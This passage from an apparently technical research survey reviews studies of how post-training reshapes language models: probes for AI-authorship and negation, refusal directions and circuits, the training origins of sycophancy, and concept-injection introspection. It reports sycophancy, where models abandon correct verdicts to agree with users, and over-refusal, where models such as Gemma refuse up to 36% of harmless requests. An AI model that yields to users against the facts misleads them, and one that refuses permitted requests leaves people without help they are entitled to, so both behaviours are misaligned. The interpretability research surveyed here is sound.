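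The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The task took no deep understanding, since classifiers that only counted words did at least as well. The models mostly failed to use the information in their answers, and they used it less after post-training. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). If a model started at chance, a drop of that size would leave it giving the AI text the higher "AI" score in only about 40% of pairs. The change varied a lot, though. Laubrock asked the question in three wordings, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three. On the summaries, the two models with a clear decline and public checkpoints, OLMo 2 and the Swiss model Apertus, lost their sensitivity during SFT, and the later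 stages changed little.

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest d′ the method can record is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
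| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Every base model contained the information, but four of the six answered poorly, and post-training fixed all four. The two Gemma base models rarely produced either answer word, so their scores are less reliable. The four models probably answered poorly because they ignored the "not". In the Apertus base model, a probe trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.43), as if it detected only whether the city and country matched. After SFT, a probe trained in the same way had a d′ of 3.05.

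### Where the readout changed

To locate these changes, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The hybrids work without further training because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights. For authorship, the lower layers affected a hybrid's score more than the upper layers did, so post-training had changed more than the last step before the answer. On the summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and its SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the SFT model's other 24 scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. Both scores lie outside the range of the original models, so stitching itself affects the scores, but the early layers were clearly enough to produce the difference. For negated statements, the important layers were roughly 9 to 16 of 32.

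Activation patching then tested which part of the prompt mattered. Each authorship prompt contained the text, followed by the question and a cue for the answer. At layer 16, giving the SFT version of Apertus the base model's states for the text left it at chance, while giving it the base model's states for the question raised its score from −0.04 to 0.41, almost the base model's level. By the middle of the network, the two checkpoints differed in how they used the text when they reached the question.

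This account fits the earlier layers less well. In the lower half of Apertus, the states of the text itself carried part of the authorship difference. The clearest exception is OLMo 2 on negated statements. At layer 12, giving the base model the SFT model's states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair, even though all later layers were still the base model's. SFT had improved how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's readout could use the improved representation. In Apertus, most of the repair lay in the positions after the statement, as we would expect if the readout had changed. Probes at the end of the prompt could not detect this difference between the models because they were already perfect in both base models. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that post-training left the representation unchanged.

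### Two thousand labels

The training data may explain why post-training harmed one judgement and repaired the other. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples determine the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgements of German news articles. In one version, the judgements concerned authorship and had correct labels. Another version used random labels, and a third asked an unrelated question about each article's topic. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers about authorship after fine-tuning.

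| Texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training with correct labels taught the model to recognise AI-written news, and the skill transferred to the newspaper segments and the summaries. On the chats, however, the same training pushed accuracy below chance, apparently because some features typical of AI news are also typical of human chat messages. A probe fitted to news in the base model also ranked the chats backwards. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Probes for the texts themselves transferred between the base and fine-tuned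 models with almost no loss.

This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can connect an existing representation to an answer, and that the labels determine which answer. It doesn't explain the original decline in authorship judgements, because the 20,000 conversations, about 2% of OLMo 2's SFT data, did not on their own reproduce the drop that followed the official training. The word "superficial" in the superficial alignment hypothesis also fits this result poorly, because the model went from near chance to near perfect on one kind of text and got worse on another, even though its representation of the text barely changed.

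### Moral content and refusal in Olmo 3

Refusal also needs a readout, since the model has to represent something about a request and turn it into an answer or a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked both parts through the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For the first part, the study subtracted internal states on neutral sentences from those on morally loaded ones, which gave one direction for each of three datasets. Together, these directions form a subspace for moral content.

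This subspace formed early. Its similarity to its final pretraining form was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated it by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed through DPO and reinforcement learning. A probe could identify moral content perfectly at every checkpoint.

The refusal direction, by contrast, had only a weak precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model and found that its similarity to the final model's refusal direction was 0.155. For unrelated directions with a matching pattern of variation, 95% of similarities fell below 0.070. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into its own final form, while its similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

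Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999 and concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction. But 0.999 compares two points within pretraining, while 0.155 compares the base model with the post-trained one. The fair comparison across post-training is between 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal, which is still a large gap. Moral content was also measured on the words of the text, and refusal on the last marker before the model's reply. Laubrock found that post-training reorganised the answer position much more than the text, so some of the gap may reflect where the measurements were taken rather than the property measured. Position probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Du and colleagues measured truth at the last token of the prompt and still found it nearly unchanged.

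Similar directions are also only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. The moral subspace turned by 40 degrees and remained usable, so a change of angle doesn't prove that training built something new. Two models could also share a direction but use it for different purposes. Determining whether the mechanism is the same would require causal tests, and the only full one in this study used a single model and 42 pairs of matched requests.

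In that test, Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal states between the two requests in each pair along a growing number of moral directions, and measured how far the model's internal signals for moral judgement and for refusal moved. Swapping 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. The effect on refusal stopped growing after the first three directions, at about the level that a single direction for harm produced. Refusal in Olmo 3 thus seems to depend on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, even though the model represents much more about the request's morality.

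The evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for the contrast between judgement and refusal includes zero, and Olmo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded set. A related test on Llama 3.1 gave nearly equal figures, 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement, so the narrow signal may be specific to Olmo 3.

### Base models that already refuse

Post-training elicits refusal rather than creating it, since base models already refuse some harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of them. Some of this could come from chatbot conversations, which have spread across the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia 12B, whose pretraining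 text predates ChatGPT, refused 13%. When the prompt opened by describing a polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, although a number of these refusals were claims that it was unable to help.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the refusal directions of chat models with the internal states of their base models. In the base models, harmful requests scored high on these directions and harmless ones low, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that safety training probably repurposes an existing representation.

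That result and the low similarities found by Du and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson can both hold, because the studies measured different things. Arditi and colleagues tested whether a base model's states for harmful and harmless requests differ along the chat model's direction. The later studies tested whether the base model's own direction, the average difference between those states, points the same way as the chat model's. The results would fit together if a base model separates harmful from harmless requests along several directions and post-training attaches refusal to one that was previously minor. On this reading, the ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining, and post-training builds most of the link from recognition to refusal.

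*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined the released OLMo checkpoints and found that the base model rarely refused, and that the estimated refusal direction had almost no influence on whether it did. By the end of SFT, the model had a working refusal direction, which stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages. The checkpoints differ in both data and training method, so comparing them shows when the change happened but not which of the two caused it.

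Yu and colleagues use evidence from circuits to argue for more continuity. They froze each base model's weights and searched for a small set of MLP neurons that would produce refusals with all the other MLP neurons switched off. With less than 1% of the MLP neurons active, the models refused 100% of harmful requests, which the researchers take as evidence that weak refusal circuits exist before safety training. But selecting neurons for producing refusals is itself a kind of training, and the search may have assembled a circuit that the base model doesn't normally use as a unit. A circuit that refused everything, without detecting harm, would also refuse 100% of harmful requests. The researchers report that the base models' ordinary refusals depended on these neurons, but the search had selected for that too.

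Their attempt to follow the circuit through safety training shows how much such findings depend on the method. When each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint, circuits at neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 78% to 98%. Independent searches on the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. Many sets of neurons seem able to produce a refusal, so the apparent continuity may come partly from where each search began.

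### The same lesson taught in different ways

If post-training builds the link to refusal, how it teaches refusal should matter. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with each of three methods. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, like DPO, trains on pairs of answers.

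In all three models, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. The circuits also differed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it was an MLP layer that promoted refusal, and after ORPO, several MLP layers shared the influence.

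These internal differences came with differences in how far refusal spread. Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on harmless requests that look suspicious. Gemma refused 36% of them after SFT and 32% after ORPO, but less than 1% after training with reasoning, while still resisting harmful requests much better than after SFT. The advantage was smaller in Llama, which refused 43% of the harmless requests even after training with reasoning. (Trained refusal may reach further still, and mask what a model would otherwise report about its own internal states.)

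The comparison does not fully isolate the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it had 11,179 prompts while the other methods had 20,000, and the written reasoning is itself extra training text. Still, the same base model ended up with different internal arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training only strengthens one inherited circuit.

Pretraining nevertheless affects how durable the new behaviour is. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, then gave all six the same post-training. One copy received ordinary web text and another received safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

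After SFT, these two copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. DPO on general preference data then lowered refusal by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24 in the safety-text copy. The four other copies gained little or no protection against this loss. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, so the effect is not limited to DPO.

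A test after SFT would not have distinguished the two copies, although pretraining had already made refusal more durable in one. The safety text gave this protection only when it came last. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers reduced that share to a few hundredths of a percent, so the same amount of text would probably do little for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

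## Yielding to a user's opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Researchers usually blame preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, point out that researchers had rarely tested this explanation against earlier training stages. Several groups tested it in 2026 and got conflicting results. Some of the conflict disappears once we separate how much a model yields on average from which questions it yields on, because the two develop differently during training.

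### One trial

The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each of which is the series of checkpoints leading to one released model. In one trial, a user describes baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example "wrong", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then replies, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable", and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible words. They test each of 240 such accounts with both first verdicts, so the results include yielding to users who are right as well as to users who are wrong.

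Models also change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time when the user said only that they had looked at the question again that evening. Capitulation is the probability that the model abandons the planted verdict when the user disagrees, minus the same probability after this neutral remark. Deference is half the increase in the model's probability of answering "wrong" when the user says "wrong" instead of "acceptable" and the planted verdict stays the same, averaged over the two planted verdicts. The Olmo 3 7B base model had a capitulation of 0.54 and a deference of 0.42, so switching the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of "wrong" by an average of 84 percentage points.

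The amount of yielding is the average over all the accounts. The item map is the full list of 240 values, which shows where the model yields most. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Instruct model were both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base, and they give in about equally on the study's factual claims (0.25 and 0.22). But on the cookie account, a user's disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

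### When the yielding starts

In Olmo 3 7B, yielding to a user's stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction-style data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. Its base model scored 0.10, which rose to 0.27 with SFT and ended at 0.30. Across 29 lineages, the median size of the change from base model to released model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others. Most base models therefore yield before any post-training, and no single stage is responsible.

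Capitulation is the rate at which a model abandons its verdict after an opposing opinion, minus the rate after a neutral remark. The published figures for Olmo 3 imply that the first rate rose from about 70% before the jump to 91% after it, while the second fell from 46% to about 32%. About two-fifths of the jump in capitulation therefore came from the model holding its verdict more often when nobody objected. Its deference to an opinion stated in the same message as the question hardly changed. Mid-training may have taught the model more about how conversations work than about pleasing people, including that a disagreement calls for a reaction and an idle remark doesn't.

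### Instruction data before post-training

The Olmo 3 jump came before post-training, but some of the mid-training text resembles SFT data. If that instruction-style text caused the jump, mid-training had roughly the same effect on Olmo 3 as SFT had on Apertus. Saying that sycophancy comes from pretraining would then be accurate about the training objective but misleading about the data. Under Lambert's broader definition of post-training, the same jump would count as happening during post-training.

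The evidence that the data caused the jump is circumstantial. The timing fits in Olmo 3, although the researchers could see the jump only with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the chat format. Apertus is a partial counterexample, because its pretraining mix also included instruction-style sources but its capitulation stayed low until SFT. Results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that most of its rise in agreement with users' opinions happened during mid-training, but it gave up correct answers under rebuttal only 24.5% of the time after mid-training, compared with 53.4% after SFT.

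Post-trained models can also influence pretraining through the text they write. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models from five families misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or wrongly solved examples. In four families, the base model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one between 0.2% and 4% as often as the tuned model. These percentages compare numbers of switches, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly at the start also had fewer chances to switch. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model switched about one and a half times as often as the tuned model. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible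 reason for the difference but could not test it.

A cleaner experiment would mid-train two copies of one model with the same objective, one with instruction-style text and one without. None of these studies did this, so their findings about when sycophancy appears in training have been established only for the particular recipes they used.

### What preference training adds

Yang and colleagues scored Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks covering giving up correct answers after a rebuttal, agreeing with opinions, and validating users who ask for personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement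 learning that followed preference training.

This is stronger evidence against the preference stage as the cause of yielding than against preference training in general. Other models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, and their answers could have passed on a tendency to agree. The rebuttal benchmark also lacks a neutral control. Olmo 3's base model scored 78% on it, higher than after any stage of post-training, but much of that score may reflect the instability that the 741-checkpoint study found when it used a neutral remark.

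Changing the preference data and training again gives better evidence on preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gave up a correct multiple-choice answer after the user objected. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% with DPO. In nearly half of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels produced 0.6%.

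The preference data contains no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. Filtering out the most suspicious examples barely reduced sycophancy, and SFT on the preferred answers raised it less than half as much as DPO did. The model apparently learned from many small differences between the two Qwen models' answers. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used answers from a pool of models, slightly lowered the sycophancy rate, but DPO with new answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Preference training can therefore greatly increase sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers.

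The same DPO stage of Olmo 3 raised Yang and colleagues' rebuttal score by only 3.3 points, so the choice of test matters too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of these conflicts by separating how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They define

lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer),

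and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces the lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1, while its post-trained version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer and leaves the second's alone, although both gave the suggestion equal weight.

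Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages and found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. Released models therefore often changed their answers less than their base models did when the suggestion came with the question, even though it pushed them no less. Every base model also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons, the base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this is priming, since only mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

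The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while released models gave up more than half of their weakly held answers. This behaviour was present from SFT onwards, and DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training creates this kind of yielding. The 741-checkpoint study found a weak form of it earlier, in Olmo 3, whose capitulation to bare challenges rose from −0.03 to 0.17 during mid-training. Yao and colleagues did not test Olmo 3, so the two studies may disagree only because its base model had already been trained on instruction-style data.

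### Which questions a model yields on

The item map has a clearer origin than the amount. To trace it, the researchers behind the 741-checkpoint study predicted each released model's map from earlier checkpoints. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge with any remark at all, which could make two maps look alike for an uninteresting reason. The researchers therefore first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, and then added that checkpoint's own item map. They report how much of the remaining error the map removes, on accounts left out of the fitting:

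share predicted = 1 − (error with the map ÷ error without it).

The table gives this share for yielding to a user's stated opinion on the moral accounts. A sibling is a model made from the same base by a different post-training route.

| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
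| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The high values for DPO are partly expected, because only reinforcement learning separates those checkpoints from the released models. The SFT column is more informative. Between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the map was already in place after SFT, and the base model's map contributed almost nothing. However, on the routes where the researchers reported it, behaviour without pressure during pretraining explained up to 45% of the variation in the final map. A released model seems to inherit some of its shaky verdicts from pretraining, but post-training largely determines which verdicts change in response to a user's opinion specifically.

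Models trained by reinforcement learning alone are an exception. For five RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 7B, the base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the map, compared with 0.09 for the Instruct model and 0.04 for the Think model. The map here covers all the kinds of pressure in the study. Training with rewards for mathematics left it almost intact (0.94), while training with rewards for following instructions changed it most (0.33). In the chat format, the five values were lower, from 0.05 to 0.76.

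We would expect this if rewards mostly reweight a model's existing behaviour, while imitating other writers replaces more of it. But the routes also differ in their data and training length. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always preserve the map, since OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its final map during that stage.

The result matters for anyone who tests a model by testing its relatives. The researchers identified the fifth of the accounts on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most to pressure. A list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint included 90% of them, and a list made from a sibling model included 50%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

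### Where the opinion enters

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a direction for sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding this direction to the internal states of the fully post-trained model made it more sycophantic. This shows that the early representation can still affect the model's behaviour after post-training, but not that the model uses it when it yields to a user's opinion without this intervention.

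Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yield to a user's opinion. They chose science questions that the model answered correctly until the prompt contained a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so that B became the correct answer. They then patched in the model's internal states from the original question, one layer at a time. This began to restore the original answer around layer 12 when the prompt contained an opinion, but only from layer 17 onwards, where the model retrieves its answer, when the letters were swapped. The opinion therefore takes effect before the model retrieves its answer and biases that retrieval.

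A few early attention heads carry the opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four most important heads with those from the opinion-free prompt, the rate of yielding fell from 100% to 13.5%. These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer, much as the box-tracking circuit passed along a position before it retrieved the object. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described an answer without using any of its words, but only four did when the user just asked, "Are you sure?" Yielding to this kind of doubt relies on other heads, several of which appear to suppress the original answer.

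The researchers repeated the search in the Llama 3.1 base model, using a flat assertion ("The answer is (B)") instead of a user's opinion. Nine of the ten most important answer-retrieval heads were the same in both models, and their average effect was 0.117 before post-training and 0.118 after. Seven of the ten opinion heads were the same, but the average effect of the post-trained model's top ten rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training left retrieval almost unchanged and amplified the components that carry a stated opinion.

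The doubling probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest after post-training. Across all the early heads, effects grew by about a third. Each effect is also measured as a share of the total shift that the opinion causes, so a larger share may mean that more of the opinion's influence passes through these heads, even if that influence hasn't grown. This would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training barely changed the influence of a user's or professor's claim in Llama 3.1. The comparison also leaves out bare doubt, where post-training seems to add the most.

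An amplified channel for opinions doesn't explain why sibling models yield on different questions. The 741-checkpoint study tested this in the Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B families by stitching the early layers of a related model to the later layers of the released model. When the first 8 layers came from the related model, the stitched model kept some of what was specific to the released model in the pattern of which questions it yields on. When the first 16 did, most of that disappeared. Layers 9 to 16 therefore help determine which questions a model yields on, and in Llama they include the layers where the opinion enters. This overlap suggests a connection, but neither study traced yielding on a particular question to particular heads.

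## Noticing an altered internal state

Researchers can add a pattern to a language model's internal states while it reads a prompt, without changing the text. Some post-trained models then correctly report that something has been added, while their base models give the same answers with or without the addition. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this ability to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and found a circuit behind it that they describe as absent from base models. If they are right, preference training did more than amplify an existing ability, and this is among the strongest cases for a mechanism that forms in post-training.

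### Injecting a concept

The experiment comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and is known as concept injection. To inject "bread", a researcher records the model's internal state just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average state for many other words. The result is a concept vector v. While the model reads a new prompt, the researcher adds this vector at one layer:

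new state = old state + α × v,

where α sets the strength of the injection. In the version Macar and colleagues used, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice something. The false-positive rate is the share of trials without an injection on which it makes the same claim, and only the gap between the two rates is evidence of detection. Identification, which means naming the right concept, is less interesting than detection because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question, but doesn't directly make the word "yes" more likely.

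At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, with no false positives in 100 controls. An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Other models do less well on this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, stronger injections increased a general bias towards "yes" but not sensitivity to injections.

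### Only after DPO

Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The post-trained version detected about 38% of the injections and had no false positives. The base model gave a positive answer on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected.

In Olmo 3.1 32B, the base model and the SFT checkpoint both often reported injected thoughts, whether or not there were any. The DPO checkpoint was the first to have about zero false positives while still detecting some injected thoughts.

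To find out what in DPO was responsible, the researchers ran their own training from the SFT checkpoint. Each run used 5,000 preference pairs once and adjusted only a small set of added weights. For one pair, the standard DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer)).

An answer's gain is its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the gap between the two answers' gains affects training. A change that raises both answers' log-probabilities equally cancels out, so the loss depends only on the difference between their gains.

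| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint (starting point) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
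| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same SFT with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 | 4.8% |

Macar and colleagues conclude that detection depends on training that contrasts answers. SFT on the preferred answers alone did not produce it. Staying close to the starting model doesn't explain it either, since a penalty for drifting away from that model didn't help SFT, and removing the reference model made DPO only slightly worse. A different loss that also compares two answers worked as well as DPO.

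The shuffled run used the same texts and loss as ordinary DPO but randomised which answer counted as preferred, and the resulting model could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Training on a contrast between answers therefore helps only if the preference is consistent. But shuffling still raised the score by 12 points from the starting checkpoint, nearly half of ordinary DPO's 26-point gain. That rise is probably not better detection, because a model that answers "yes" equally often in both conditions scores zero. The negative scores may partly reflect the grading, because injections can garble a model's answers and the judge, another language model, counted incoherent answers as "no".

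The effect is also small, and it disappeared (−0.3) when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. In Gemma, the best DPO run from the base model reached +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. The controlled runs therefore explain a modest effect in Olmo but leave most of the much larger effect in Gemma unexplained.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the post-trained Gemma. They replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45 of 62 reduced detection most, from 39% to 24%. To look inside the MLP layers, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that express a layer's output as a sum of features.

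They found two kinds of feature:

- **Gates** promote the answer "no". The most important one, in layer 45, normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". It is most active when there is no injection and falls silent as an injection grows stronger.
- **Evidence carriers** sit in earlier layers and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts (one for geological terms responds to "granite") and others to many, such as features for interjections. They number in the hundreds of thousands.

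An injected concept activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "no". When the researchers returned up to 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25% of the time. No small group of evidence carriers had a comparable effect, but resetting all the carriers that feed the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

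Injecting a concept vector does more than push Gemma towards answering "yes". For pairs of concepts that Gemma detects easily, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors, then the reverse of that difference. Both injections triggered detection in 23% of the pairs. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector would have reversed its effect.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation. They worked directly with attention heads in post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 12 billion weights. The models had to identify which of ten tokens had received an injection, or answer "none". In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads helped select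 which one. Restoring the 32 heads to their values from a run without an injection suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried information about the position.

Macar and colleagues found that removing attention had little effect, but they removed it one layer at a time, and the 32 attention heads Zou and colleagues identified are spread over several layers. In both studies, a separate step determines whether the model reports anything. Zou and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show when in training the circuit forms.

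The evidence that the circuit is missing from base models is weaker than the summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests. Of the three gates that Macar and colleagues compared, two showed the same pattern in the base model, though much more weakly, and only the third lacked it. They also analysed the base model with transcoders trained on the post-trained model, which could miss features that work slightly differently in the base model. Replacing layers in the base model had no clear effect on its detection claims, but those claims didn't depend on the injection even before the replacement. This test therefore can't distinguish a missing detector from one that is present but doesn't affect the answer.

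### An anomaly, then a guess

How much DPO had to build depends on what the models detect, which seems to be quite unspecific. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), Qwen3-235B often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model were reading the injected concept imperfectly, its mistakes should resemble that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects that something is unusual and then guesses what. Their controls also show that much depends on the setting, since with injections at certain layers the model was as ready to report an injection in another model as in itself.

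Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the anomaly has to be an injection. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected into its internal states. Four open models frequently labelled these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. A mechanism that responds to any odd state would explain this, and it would form more easily than one that monitors internal states as such.

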